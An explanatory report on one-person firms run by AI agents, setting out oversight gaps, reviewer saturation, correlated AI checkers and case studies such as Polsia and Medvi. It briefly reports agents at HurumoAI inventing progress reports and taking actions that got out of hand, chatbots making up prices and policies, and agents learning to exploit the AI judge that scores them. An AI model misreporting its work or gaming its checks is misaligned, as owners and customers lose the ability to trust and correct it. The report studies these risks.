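# How regulators, enterprise customers and insurers could limit the size of highly automated firms

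## What is a highly automated firm, and who outside it could limit its size?

A highly automated firm is a company in which AI agents run most of the daily operations and which has very few employees relative to its sales or number of customers. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions such as sending messages, changing code or moving money. Such a firm may consist of one owner who sets prices and decides what to build, while agents write the software, place advertisements, answer customers and pay refunds.

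Some companies were valuable with few employees before AI agents existed. Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for roughly $1 billion in 2012 (Nolan, *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, 2026). But Instagram ran one product that worked in much the same way for every user. Agents now also take on work that used to grow with each additional customer, such as support, sales calls and complaints, so a company can add customers without hiring people to deal with them. "Size" here means the volume of business (sales, customers or transactions), not the number of staff.

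### How many there are

The most direct counts come from Stripe, which processes online payments. According to Hindustan Times' *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee*, a reprint of a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article, thousands of solo operators on Stripe's platform have revenue above $1 million. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with revenue above $10 million nearly tripled.

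These figures are probably a better guide to the trend than to the level. Stripe economists Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026) write in *The age of the solopreneur* that the company cannot tell solo businesses from employers when they sign up, so it must use other information to infer which users work alone. Official statistics were even less helpful for a long time. Until 2022, the US Census Bureau assumed that any business above a certain revenue must have employees, and it classified solo businesses above that threshold as employers regardless of what their owners had declared.

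Most one-person businesses make far less than a million dollars a year. The Census figures that Nolan cites, 29.8 million US businesses without employees and about $1.7 trillion in revenue, work out at roughly $57,000 each. But the gap between the top and the middle is widening. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) covers startups that a single founder incorporated through a Stripe service. These founders have no cofounder but may have staff. In 2025 the median startup earned 23% less in its first six months than the median a year earlier, while revenue at the top tenth rose by 19%. Founders in the top tenth made 61 times as much as the median founder, up from about 34 times four years earlier. Any limit on size would therefore affect a small, fast-growing group of firms and leave most freelancers and shopkeepers alone.

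The academic evidence is about companies with fewer employees, rather than companies with none. The Wall Street Journal article mentions a Harvard Business School study of 50,000 startups in which those focused on AI had 25% fewer employees. The study is evidently Kim and Koning's 2026 working paper, *AI-Native Firms*. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the 25% comes from nearly 2,900 startups that went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and the difference was 12% in the much larger sample of venture-backed companies. Both numbers compare firms of the same industry and age group. Without that adjustment, the average AI startup in the Y Combinator sample had about 13 workers and the average other startup had 42.

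A company with thirteen workers is small, but not highly automated in the sense above. The effect was far larger in service industries such as healthcare and media, where AI-native firms had roughly 30% of the headcount of their peers. Kim and Koning attribute the pattern mainly to firms that build AI into the product they sell, so that software does the work a service company's staff would have done. Giving employees AI tools did not predict smaller teams. Their results are correlations, and they compare headcount with investors' valuation of a company, which is a poor measure of how many customers or transactions each worker is responsible for. A separate study of nearly 95,000 US startups, UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, similarly describes firms that raise money and reach milestones with fewer workers.

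The best-documented extreme case is Polsia, a company that Ben Broca launched in December 2025 and whose only employee is Broca himself. Polsia sells agents that set up and run small online businesses for its customers. The agents write the code, buy the advertising, send the sales emails and handle support. By July 2026 Polsia had 10,000 paying customers and was on track for $10 million in revenue that year, according to the Hindustan Times article, and Broca had raised $30 million from investors.

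The revenue figures are Broca's own, and what they count has changed. In Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*, a February 2026 interview that calls him Ben Cera, he put the run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) at about $693,000. That included all sales by customers' businesses, although Polsia keeps only 20% of them. Those sales were tiny at the time, since the most successful business was making around $50 a month. The run rate was $4.5 million in March and had reached $10 million by Mixergy's *Polsia*, a second interview in May, amid complaints that many customers soon leave. At February's price of $49 a month, 10,000 subscriptions would bring in about $5.9 million a year, so a good part of the $10 million would have to come from extra tasks, advertising and other charges. Even the lower figure represents more business than one person could have handled a few years ago.

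### Who does the work when nobody is on the payroll

A firm with one person on its payroll can still rely on the work of people outside it. Broca describes a "virtual team". He told Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, that he can use a law firm instead of an in-house lawyer, and a company that provides infrastructure for agents instead of an infrastructure team. Startups were already replacing staff with outside specialists in marketing, law and design before agents could do much. The telehealth company Medvi, which also has a tiny payroll, relies on outside doctors and pharmacies.

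A contractor is a person the firm hires for a piece of work. A supplier is another company that delivers a service, using its own employees. A rented platform, such as a cloud service or an AI model that the firm pays for by use, may involve no human attention to the particular customer. Revenue per employee leaves out all three, so it overstates how much business each person handles. It also leaves out costs. Nolan reports that AI bills at lean startups can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, comparable to the salaries they replace. Broca was losing money on many accounts while he paid for Anthropic's Claude models, and switched to free Chinese ones.

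Outsiders add to a firm's oversight only if they have both the access and the duty to look at what its agents do. Broca told Garfinkle that his suppliers have an incentive for him to become as big as possible. That gives them little reason to tell him to slow down.

### The oversight gap

Every business that sells online has to handle refunds, and Polsia's agents already grant them. Suppose a subscription company lets an agent decide refund requests, and the agent can settle 2,000 a day. This is the company's operational capacity for refunds, meaning how much business it can carry out in a given time. The owner has two hours a day for checking and needs three minutes to read each case, so the owner can check 40 a day. This is the company's oversight capacity, meaning how much of the business its people, with their tools, can check, correct and answer for. The oversight gap is the amount by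 which operational capacity exceeds oversight capacity, here 1,960 requests a day.

The words "with their tools" matter in that definition. If the owner limits automatic refunds to $50, gets an alert when the daily total jumps and can reverse a wrong decision quickly, then the owner can reasonably answer for many cases that nobody has read. Sampling also helps, but even a careful reviewer will usually miss rare mistakes. A random sample of forty cases has a 98.5% chance of including an example of a mistake that affects one refund in ten, but only about a 4% chance for a mistake that affects one in a thousand, which still affects two customers every day.

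Agents' mistakes can also be common. An agent that gets a policy wrong can repeat the error with every customer who asks until somebody notices, while a clerk's misunderstanding affects only the customers that clerk serves. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist.

The proportions are more extreme at Polsia. Broca said in the February interview that each subscription includes one task a night, which the system chooses and carries out by itself. With 10,000 subscribers that could mean 10,000 tasks a night, and a person checking them for eight hours would have less than three seconds for each. When the interviewer asked about sales emails that Polsia was sending for a tool to find cheap Teslas, Broca had not heard of the business and said he had no time to look at every one. At the time he still approved the new platform features that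 an agent proposed and built, but he could imagine letting the system release them without him if it judged them safe.

Some founders run into the gap and reverse some of their automation. Maor Shlomo built Base44, a service that creates software from plain descriptions, without the staff of more than 100 he had at his previous company. Nolan describes how Shlomo used agents to test the product and sort user feedback, but shut down his customer support bot after two weeks because he needed to read the tickets himself to know what was happening. With nobody to watch the servers overnight, he set an alarm for every two or three hours. One night this let him catch a failure within ten minutes that would otherwise have lasted about six hours. He sold the company to Wix, a larger software firm, for $80 million in June 2025, partly because he lacked the marketing expertise to take it further.

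Shlomo's case suggests that some firms will stay small, or stop being independent, without outside pressure. Technical limits may also keep firms small. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms made up of humans and AI systems, predicts a rise of smaller firms. It bases this on findings that uncoordinated groups of agents can amplify errors up to 17-fold and fail on 41–87% of workflows. Better technology could lift this limit, which would raise operational capacity without necessarily improving oversight.

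A firm with a wide gap might still run for years with nobody checking and no one harmed, if its agents rarely err and the stakes are low. Large conventional companies have gaps too, but when something goes wrong they can usually move people from other work, which a firm with one employee cannot do.

### What outsiders can withhold

An owner has reasons to keep growing the firm despite the gap. Growth brings in revenue at once, while the cost of unnoticed mistakes tends to come later and may fall on somebody else. This is why parties outside the firm matter. Regulators, enterprise customers and insurers each have something that a growing firm may need, so they could limit its size.

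A regulator can withhold permission to operate. This power is strong in fields such as banking or medicine, where a firm needs a licence before it can serve anyone. It is much weaker for ordinary consumer software, which anybody can sell in most countries, so regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong.

An enterprise customer, a large organisation that examines its suppliers before and during a contract, can withhold the contract. Polsia has thousands of customers paying about $49 a month, so losing any one of them would do it little harm. A single buyer matters more to a firm like Claire Vo's, whose product-documentation app has customers ranging from financial services to healthcare firms. According to the Hindustan Times article, Vo ran it alone for nine months before hiring an engineer.

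An insurer can refuse to cover a firm. Many small firms could trade without insurance, at their own risk, but large buyers commonly ask suppliers for proof of it, and a regulator can make it a condition of a licence. A firm that is refused cover can therefore lose a contract or a licence.

Liability insurance covers harm that the insured firm does to others, not damage to its own property. The firm pays a yearly premium, and when a customer or a stranger makes a claim, the insurer pays the compensation and usually the legal fees, up to a maximum called the policy limit. Suppose a firm has a limit of $1 million, its agent deletes a client's records, and a court awards the client $1.4 million. The insurer pays $1 million, and the firm must pay the other $400,000. If the policy has an exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss from the cover) for harm caused by AI, the insurer pays nothing.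 Insurers in turn buy insurance from reinsurers, which take on part of the losses in return for part of the premiums. They need this most when many losses could happen at once. An insurer can easily pay a few hundred unrelated claims a year, but one faulty AI model could produce thousands of claims in a week from all the firms that use it. When reinsurers will not share such a risk, ordinary insurers tend to sell less cover for it or exclude it.

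These powers can restrain growth through a size cap or a growth condition. A size cap is a fixed limit on a firm's assets, customers, fleet or transactions. For example, the subscription company might be limited to 10,000 customers, however good its controls are. A growth condition lets the firm pass a set point once it has shown adequate oversight, for instance by proving it can find and reverse a wrong refund within two days. The condition gives the owner a reason to improve the controls but, unlike a cap, requires someone outside the firm to judge whether they are good enough.

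Often an outsider imposes neither and only makes growth more expensive. Suppose each customer pays $49 a month and costs $35 to serve. If a higher insurance premium adds $2 per customer, growth is still profitable, and the firm can pay the premium and keep growing with the same gap. If it adds $15, the firm loses $1 a month on each new customer, and growth stops as it would under a cap. Fixed costs can instead encourage growth. A compliance officer paid $150,000 a year takes 15% of revenue at a firm with $1 million in sales but 1.5% at one with $10 million, so a requirement to hire one is hardest on the smallest firms and gives the others a reason to grow.

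## How much business can a few people oversee?

Long before AI agents existed, economists asked why a successful firm does not keep growing until it runs its whole industry. Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the chance of a monopoly profit gives every firm a reason to expand without end, so something must hold firms back. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace the first answers to Robinson (1934) and Coase (1937), who both pointed to the difficulty of coordination. Coase compared the cost of managing a firm's own staff to do a job with the cost of buying the job from another firm, which includes finding a supplier, agreeing on a price and enforcing the contract. A firm grows until one more department would cost more to manage than its work would cost on the market.

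Williamson explained in 1967 why managing gets harder with size. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) describes his model, in which information loses some accuracy each time it passes through a layer of management. If each layer passes on 90% of what the owner intended, 73% survives three layers and 59% survives five. Each new layer lets the firm employ more people, but those at the bottom do less and less of what the owner wants. Economists call this loss of control, and it eventually makes further growth unprofitable.

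### Do the old limits apply to AI agents?

Hadfield and Koh argue that these limits come from human traits that agents may not share. People pass on what they know slowly and incompletely, while agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most people dislike work, so firms pay for supervision, but a developer can in principle design an agent that does not shirk. A firm can also copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. If agents solve these problems, a few large firms might operate across many industries.

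This argument is about what could happen, and the same chapter gives a good reason to doubt it. Developers cannot specify everything they want from an agent, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every situation. Nobody can therefore be sure what an agent is optimising for, and an agent that never shirks may still work hard at the wrong thing. A highly automated firm also has hardly any of Williamson's layers, because the owner instructs the agents directly or through one coordinating agent. The owner therefore has no middle managers who might lose the message, but also none to catch mistakes.

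Klein and Wieczorek accept that better monitoring favours large firms, but add that a firm's knowledge goes out of date. In logistics or manufacturing, where methods change slowly, they expect AI to make firms bigger. In law, medicine or software, a firm that does everything itself must keep rewriting its own systems, while a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. So they expect these fields to break up into many tiny specialists, coordinated by a few very large platforms. They have not tested this prediction, and they founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

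The prediction also depends on checking remaining inexpensive when several suppliers work on one task. In the model, checking a task that involves k suppliers costs bk^γ + dqk², where b and d are constants. The first part is the cost of checks that the firm can reuse, such as a standard test. If γ is below 1, this part grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. With γ at one half, for example, quadrupling the number of suppliers only doubles it. The second part is the cost of checking that the suppliers' results fit together, and q measures how much those results depend on each other. This part grows with the square of k because the checks compare pairs of suppliers, and three suppliers form three pairs while ten form 45. In a bank's ledger, where all the entries have to agree with each other, the second part makes up most of the cost and the small specialists lose their advantage.

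### What checking costs

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy based on the difference between the cost of doing work and the cost of checking it. The model starts with a single task. The cost of having an agent do it equals the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so the cost falls as either grows. A firm gives the task to an agent once this cost drops below the wage of a person who could do it.

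Checking a result costs w × t / S, where w is the checker's wage, t is the time until a mistake becomes apparent, and S is the checker's experience. A programming error may appear within milliseconds and a bad investment only after years, so the investment is much more expensive to check. Waiting counts as a cost because the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experienced people can foresee many problems without waiting, but they charge more. If a checker with twice the experience earns three times as much, the check costs 50% more. The firm checks a task only when the cost is below its checking budget, which reflects how much the task is worth and how much a mistake would hurt the firm.

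Suppose an economy has ten equally large kinds of task. Agents can do eight of them more cheaply than people can. People can afford to check six, including one that agents do not do. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do minus the share that people can check, which is 80% − 60% = 20%. The "verifiable share" is the share that agents can do and people can check, here 50%. This leaves 30% of tasks that agents do and nobody can afford to check. As Catalini and colleagues acknowledge, the 30% is a better guide to risk than the 20%, because being able to check a human's work does not make an agent's work safer. The oversight gap applies the same idea to one firm and measures it in cases instead of kinds of task.

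In the model, a firm has a reason to use agents for work it cannot check because it earns revenue from all the work but pays for only part of the harm. It sets its checking budget to minimise the cost of checking plus ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of work that agents do, 1 − s is the fraction that goes unchecked, 1 − τ is how far the unchecked work departs from what people wanted, and ℓ is how much of the resulting harm the firm has to pay for. When ℓ is zero, this expression is zero, and the firm spends as little on checking as it can get away with. When ℓ is high, checking is worth the money and becomes worth more as L grows, so the firm has a reason to check more as it expands. Better checking methods also spill over between firms, since competitors can learn from methods that one firm bore the full cost of developing.

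Much of the model is assumption. Catalini and colleagues prove that agents will eventually be able to do nearly every task while human experience still limits checking, but the proof assumes that more computing power makes tasks cheaper to do and not cheaper to check. They do not estimate either cost from data. The model also allows for tools that make checking cheaper by revealing mistakes sooner, so the result depends on whether those tools improve as fast as the agents.

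They also expect checking to get harder over time, because agents take over the junior work in which people learn to recognise mistakes. They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The decline fits their prediction but doesn't directly measure how well anyone checks. Their point about private incentives is better supported, because it depends only on a firm keeping the gains from unchecked work and escaping part of the losses.

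### Two reviewers and 50,000 decisions

Suppose a firm's agents decide 50,000 cases a day and get 100 of them wrong. The firm has two employees, who each review 60 cases a day, or one every eight minutes. If they choose cases at random, their 120 cases will contain 0.24 errors on average (120 × 100/50,000). They will find about one error every four days, while the agents make about 400. To review every case, the firm would need about 833 reviewers (50,000/60), which would eliminate most of the savings from automation.

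Suppose the firm has a screen, a program that picks out suspicious cases, and it flags 500 cases that contain 80 of the 100 errors. About eight reviewers can read all of these. The firm's two reviewers can read 120 of them and find about 19 errors a day, which is 80 times as many as before. They could read every flagged case if the firm decided no more than 12,000 cases a day. The same two people can therefore oversee 120 cases a day without the screen or 12,000 with it. But if the volume doubles and the screen stays the same, the firm still needs twice as many reviewers.

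The number of reviewers the firm needs depends mostly on false alarms. This screen wrongly flags 420 of the 49,900 correct decisions, or less than 1%. If it flagged 5%, reviewers would have to check about 2,500 false alarms to find the same 80 errors, and the firm would need 43 people instead of eight.

The screen also misses 20 errors a day, or more than 7,000 a year, and the firm would have trouble noticing because only one in 2,475 of the cases the screen lets through is wrong. Two people who did nothing but read those cases would find an error about once every 21 working days. If they found none for two weeks, the owner could easily conclude that there are none.

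Adding prices to the example shows the incentive problem. If a reviewer costs $300 a day, each review costs $5. Reading everything then costs $250,000 a day, or $2,500 for each error found. Reading only the flagged cases costs $2,500 a day, or about $31 for each error found. If a wrong decision costs the customer $200 and the firm has to pay $100 of that, the screen and its eight reviewers save the firm $8,000 a day, well above their cost. If most customers never notice the errors and the firm pays only $20 per error on average, the reviewers save it $1,600 a day but cost $2,500. The firm is then better off without them, even though they would prevent $16,000 a day in customer losses.

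Catalini and colleagues also derive a limit on size from their model. The amount of agent work should not exceed the harm that people are willing to tolerate divided by the harm that gets past the checks per unit of work. Suppose the firm in the example may let through at most 20 errors a day. Without checks, it could decide 10,000 cases a day, since the agents get one in 500 wrong. With the screen and eight reviewers who catch 80% of the errors, it could decide 50,000. Anyone who wanted to enforce this limit as a condition on growth would need to know both the error rate and the catch rate, and the firm itself may know neither.

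### What happens when reviewers have too much to read

Reviewers may also miss errors in the work they check, which the example has so far ignored. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Reviewers start to trust the output because it is usually right. Repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the knowledge they would need to disagree. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through, so the firm may have no warning. Work that passes through several agents is even harder to review, because someone has to piece together the reasons for a decision from several logs.

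Faster reviewing can sometimes catch more errors. If the two reviewers spend two minutes on each case instead of eight, they can read 480 of the 500 flagged cases instead of 120. Those 480 cases contain about 77 errors. Careful reading of 120 cases finds 19, so the faster method is better if the reviewers still catch more than a quarter of the 77. But the firm's records will then show 480 reviewed cases, and everyone will treat the errors the reviewers missed as approved decisions.

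Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the queue to test whether reviewers still notice mistakes. If a firm plants 50 and the reviewers catch 35, they miss about 30% of errors of that kind. The test doesn't measure how often they miss kinds of error the firm hasn't thought of. The report also recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. A firm that followed this advice would tie its growth to the size of its staff, much as legal staffing ratios do.

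The best description of what reviewers do in practice comes from software. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put a lot of effort into instructions and plans before an agent started, rarely watched it work, and did most of their checking afterwards. One developer read and approved every line of code that other systems relied on.

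But agents produce a great deal of code, and the developers understood it less well than code they had written themselves. Whenever they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else. Many took shortcuts. They approved the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, accepted code because it passed its tests, or skimmed a summary of the changes. When they did not know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

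An interview study can show how people review agents' work but not how many errors they miss. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, and both agents and working habits have changed since then. Still, the participants were experienced, had generous resources and gave their agents fairly small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect others to find oversight harder. Those others probably include the owner of a one-person firm, who has to check contracts, accounts and advertising as well as code, much of it outside their expertise.

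An owner's expertise may also fade. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on a long line of research on automation, including Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. It is a position paper with no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people using chatbots. But the mechanism is plausible for a small firm, because a founder who automates customer support from the first day never learns what a normal complaint looks like. Maor Shlomo avoided this at Base44 by going back to reading the tickets himself. Reid and colleagues advise firms to leave some decisions to people so that they stay in practice.

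Reviewers can also make things worse by overturning correct decisions. Hadfield and Koh mention a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone did better than combinations of people and AI. Suppose reviewers of the 50,000 cases correct 60% of the errors they see but wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions. If they read every case, they fix 60 errors and create 499 new ones. If they read only the flagged cases, they fix 48 and create about four. When agents are right 99.8% of the time, hiring 833 reviewers or requiring a person to approve every decision could leave customers worse off.

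The agents in these examples make mistakes but report honestly on what they did. Agents were less honest at HurumoAI, a startup that the journalist Evan Ratliff tried to run with agents as its executives and employees. Sood (2025) reports in *AI-First Tiny Companies* that they produced code and plans quickly but also made up progress reports and took actions that got out of hand, so they needed constant supervision. Sood concludes that giving agents more freedom helps a tiny firm up to a point, after which errors pile up faster than people can correct them.

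This evidence comes from one company using 2025 agents, and Sood gives no count of the errors. The invented reports still matter more than the other failures, because an owner with little time reads the reports and not the work. A screen that relies on the agents' own reports would miss these errors too. The owner needs a source that the agents do not write, such as the bank balance, customers' replies or automatic logs of each action, which insurers may also want to see.

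### Can AI check AI?

If people are too slow, a firm could let AI do the checking. The screen in the example may already be an AI system, and the firm could add more. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm checks work with either a person or a computer, whichever is cheaper, and the computer keeps getting cheaper. Suppose one AI checker catches 80% of the 100 daily errors and leaves 20. If a second and a third each catch 80% of what remains, the second leaves four and the third fewer than one, so three cheap programs would do better than the screen and its eight reviewers.

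This calculation works only if the checkers fail independently. Suppose the first checker misses 20 errors because its model gets a certain kind of case wrong. If the second and third checkers run on the same model, they will probably get it wrong too. In that case, all 20 errors get through, each with three approvals on record. If the overlap is only partial, and the first two checkers are both bound to miss 15 of the 20 errors, the second checker reduces the total only from 20 to 16.

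It is crucial to know how much checkers' errors overlap in practice, but the theoretical work gives no estimate. Catalini and colleagues include a penalty in their model for using AI to check AI, but they only assume that it is large. Hadfield and Koh say that agents' errors might be more correlated than people's, since many firms use copies of the same agent. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The crash shows that automated systems can go wrong together, but none of those systems had the job of checking another.

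Reid and colleagues add that an AI judge may agree too readily with the system it evaluates. If developers also use the judge's scores to train an agent, the agent can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. People may then trust the agreement too much. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same prompt to two different agents and had more confidence in the result when they agreed. This is sensible if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

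A firm can reduce the overlap by using models from different developers, but some shared errors will remain. Two unrelated models given the same outdated refund policy will approve the same wrong refunds. Giving the checker different information helps more. For example, a program can compare each refund with the original payment, or test software by running it instead of reading the code. Catalini and colleagues use the term "easy verification" for cases where checking a result takes much less work than producing or fully understanding it, as with a mathematical proof.

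How much business a few people can oversee depends a lot on the trade. A firm that matches invoices to payments can check nearly all its work automatically, so two people might safely run a very large one. Legal advice is harder to check because a mistake may not surface for years and, as Reid and colleagues note, it takes a qualified practitioner to assess the work. If a law firm relies on AI checkers that all miss the same kind of mistake, it may not find out until clients start to lose cases.

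Even a few people can also guard against the sudden, widespread failures that AI checkers are most likely to share, if they review cases at random. The 100 errors a day in the example are an average, so the agents might make no errors for 99 days and then, after a faulty update, get 10,000 cases wrong in one day. AI checkers built on the same updated model could approve all of them. Two people who read 120 random cases that day would see about 24 errors and could stop the agents before the next morning. A firm with two reviewers might do best to have them read some flagged cases and some random ones, and to let software handle the rest.

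The reviewers need the authority to stop the agents, and somebody has to answer to customers for what goes wrong. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can penalize an AI system or hold it to account. However good the checkers become, the people in the firm remain answerable for all 50,000 decisions, including those that only software has checked.

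## Do lawsuits and penalties restrain a firm that outgrows its oversight?

Most firms don't need permission to grow. If a firm harms someone, a court or regulator can make it pay afterwards, and that prospect should make the owner careful beforehand. The firm with 50,000 decisions a day had a reason to employ eight reviewers when each error cost it $100, but not when each cost $20. Lawsuits and penalties largely determine whether a real firm's errors cost it enough to justify employing reviewers.

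Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs, is probably the best test case. It reached hundreds of millions of dollars in sales with two people on its payroll, and both regulators and private plaintiffs have pursued it.

### How Medvi grew

Matthew Gallagher built Medvi in two months for $20,000, according to an April 2026 New York Times profile that The Indian Express republished. He used more than a dozen AI tools to write the software and the website, make the advertisements and answer customers. Two suppliers, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handled doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance, while Medvi found the customers. CareValidate, an Atlanta company, sells what amounts to a kit for starting a telehealth business. Its software connects patients with online doctors, who write the prescriptions, and with pharmacies, which fill and ship them. OpenLoop Health offers a similar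 service.

Medvi started with GLP-1 drugs, a class that includes semaglutide (sold as Wegovy and Ozempic) and tirzepatide (sold as Zepbound and Mounjaro). It offered compounded versions, which pharmacies prepare themselves and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. Federal law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs but makes an exception during shortages, and both drugs were in short supply when Medvi opened in September 2024.

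Medvi gained 300 customers in its first month and another 1,000 in its second. Its 2025 sales were $401 million, which the Times checked against the company's accounts. The forecast for 2026 was $1.8 billion. Gallagher said at the time of the profile that sales were more than $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year, so the forecast assumed that Medvi would keep growing fast. Gallagher employs only his brother Elliot, but also uses two contract engineers and several outside agencies. Hims & Hers, an older competitor, had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue in 2025.

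Some of Medvi's early mistakes are what one would expect from a firm with a wide oversight gap. Its customer service chatbot made up prices, which Gallagher honoured, and told people that Medvi sold hair-loss drugs when it did not. The chatbot also passed callers who wanted a human to Gallagher's phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls before he arranged for CareValidate and OpenLoop to take them. In March 2025 he changed a detail on the website and went for a hike. An advertising agency rang to ask why no orders had come in for an hour. Nobody else was there to repair the site, so he ran home. He thinks he lost about 200 customers because of the failure.

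Medvi paid for all of these mistakes itself, and Gallagher responded by adding outside help. The practices that attracted regulators' attention, by contrast, helped Medvi sell.

### The FDA letter and the lawsuits

On February 20, 2026, the FDA sent Medvi a warning letter about the website medvi.io. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the FDA objected that the site falsely presented Medvi as the compounder of its drugs. The FDA also objected to the claim that its drugs had the "same active ingredient" as Wegovy and the other brands, because this implied that the agency had approved or evaluated them. It told Medvi that if it did not fix these violations, its products could be seized or a court could issue an injunction, and that there might be other violations the letter had not listed.

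In a public statement on April 8, Gallagher answered that medvi.io was the site of an affiliate, an outside marketer that earns a commission on the customers it sends, and that Medvi itself had never received an FDA letter. The evidence is mostly against this account. The FDA addressed the letter to Medvi LLC at a Medvi email address. According to Dupré's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, medvi.io had no affiliate notice when the news site Futurism first wrote about it in May 2025, and it directed questions to Medvi's own help desk. In December 2025, the month the FDA's findings refer to, Medvi's main site showed the same misleading images of Medvi-labelled bottles. An affiliate may have taken over medvi.io at some point, but Medvi did not answer when Dupré asked who the affiliate was and when it took over.

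Complaints about Medvi's advertising began before the letter. The National Consumers League (2025) named Medvi and Hims, among others, in a September 2025 petition to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about misleading promotion of compounded GLP-1 drugs. In December a group of state attorneys general (2025) complained to Meta about weight-loss advertising on its platforms and cited a Medvi ad that guaranteed "no side effects". In early April 2026 Buntz searched Meta's public ad library for Medvi and found more than 5,000 active ads. Many ran under the names of doctors who apparently do not exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates accounted for perhaps 30% of Medvi's advertising, and that Medvi works to take down undisclosed AI doctors when it finds them.

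*The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) traces five court cases that involve Medvi. Two plaintiffs sued over unsolicited text messages. Medvi did not respond to the first suit, which the plaintiff later dropped, and it denies the allegations in the second. A third case, from March 2026, is a class action, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many people with the same complaint. The plaintiff alleges that Medvi paid affiliates to send spam with false sender details, and seeks $1,000 per email for a class of at least 100,000 people. If the court awarded the full amount for one email to each of 100,000 people, Medvi would owe $100 million, a quarter of its 2025 sales.

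The fourth case concerns tirzepatide tablets that the plaintiff bought through Medvi. The plaintiff alleges that they cannot work because digestion destroys the drug before it reaches the blood. The defendants are OpenLoop and a pharmacy, not Medvi. OpenLoop has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it only provides infrastructure, that independent clinicians make the medical decisions, and that the plaintiff does not allege that OpenLoop owns Medvi or any of the other sites. Medvi attributes the FDA letter and many of the ads to affiliates. When a firm's work is spread across this many companies, a plaintiff has to establish who was responsible before anyone pays.

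In the last case, a marketing affiliate sued Medvi for about $1.06 million in unpaid commissions. Gallagher said under oath that Medvi had the money to pay and chose not to. In early March 2026, the judge let the affiliate secure the full amount against the assets of both Medvi and Gallagher, who had personally guaranteed the company's payments under the contract.

### Did any of this slow Medvi down?

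Medvi had plenty of warning before the FDA wrote to it. The first lawsuit and Futurism's report on its fake patient photos both came in May 2025, yet its sales that year reached $401 million. Medvi reported 250,000 customers at the end of 2025, and its homepage claimed more than 500,000 patients in April 2026. Both figures come from the company and may not count the same thing, but they show no sign of a slowdown in the weeks after the letter.

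The FDA's letter came 17 months after Medvi opened and a year after the agency declared the semaglutide shortage over. The agency asked Medvi to change its claims, not to reduce its sales. Archived pages reviewed by Dupré suggest that Medvi removed the bottle images from its homepage after the letter, although another page on the site still had them in April. Journalists seem to have had a more visible effect. After Business Insider asked Gallagher about the invented doctors, the number of active Medvi-related ads fell from more than 5,000 to about 2,800.

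Sales figures after that are not public. Gallagher owns the whole company and has no outside investors to report to, so the $1.8 billion remains a forecast. Medvi stayed in business. *MEDVi QUAD ED Reviews 2026* (2026), a paid advertisement from June 29, promoted its erectile dysfunction treatment and contained affiliate links.

A change in what Medvi may sell could slow its growth more than any of the lawsuits. Since the shortages ended, many sellers of compounded GLP-1 drugs have added an ingredient such as vitamin B12 and argued that the result is no longer a copy of the approved drug. Buntz reports that on April 1, 2026, the FDA said such a product may still be a copy unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for the particular patient. Strict enforcement could remove much of the market for these drugs, regardless of how many employees a seller has.

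### Was the small staff to blame?

Medvi's letter was one of 30 that the FDA sent to telehealth companies in the same batch. Foley & Lardner's *GLP‑1 Compliance* cites claims that the FDA criticised, such as "Generic Zepbound", and the list of recipients that Moon, Alkire and Close compiled includes well over a dozen little-known brands. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading online claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026) counts more than 40 similar letters in late 2025 and another 25 in June 2026. In total, the FDA sent more than 95 letters about similar advertising over about nine months. It was still sending them in June, which suggests that the earlier letters had not deterred the rest of the industry.

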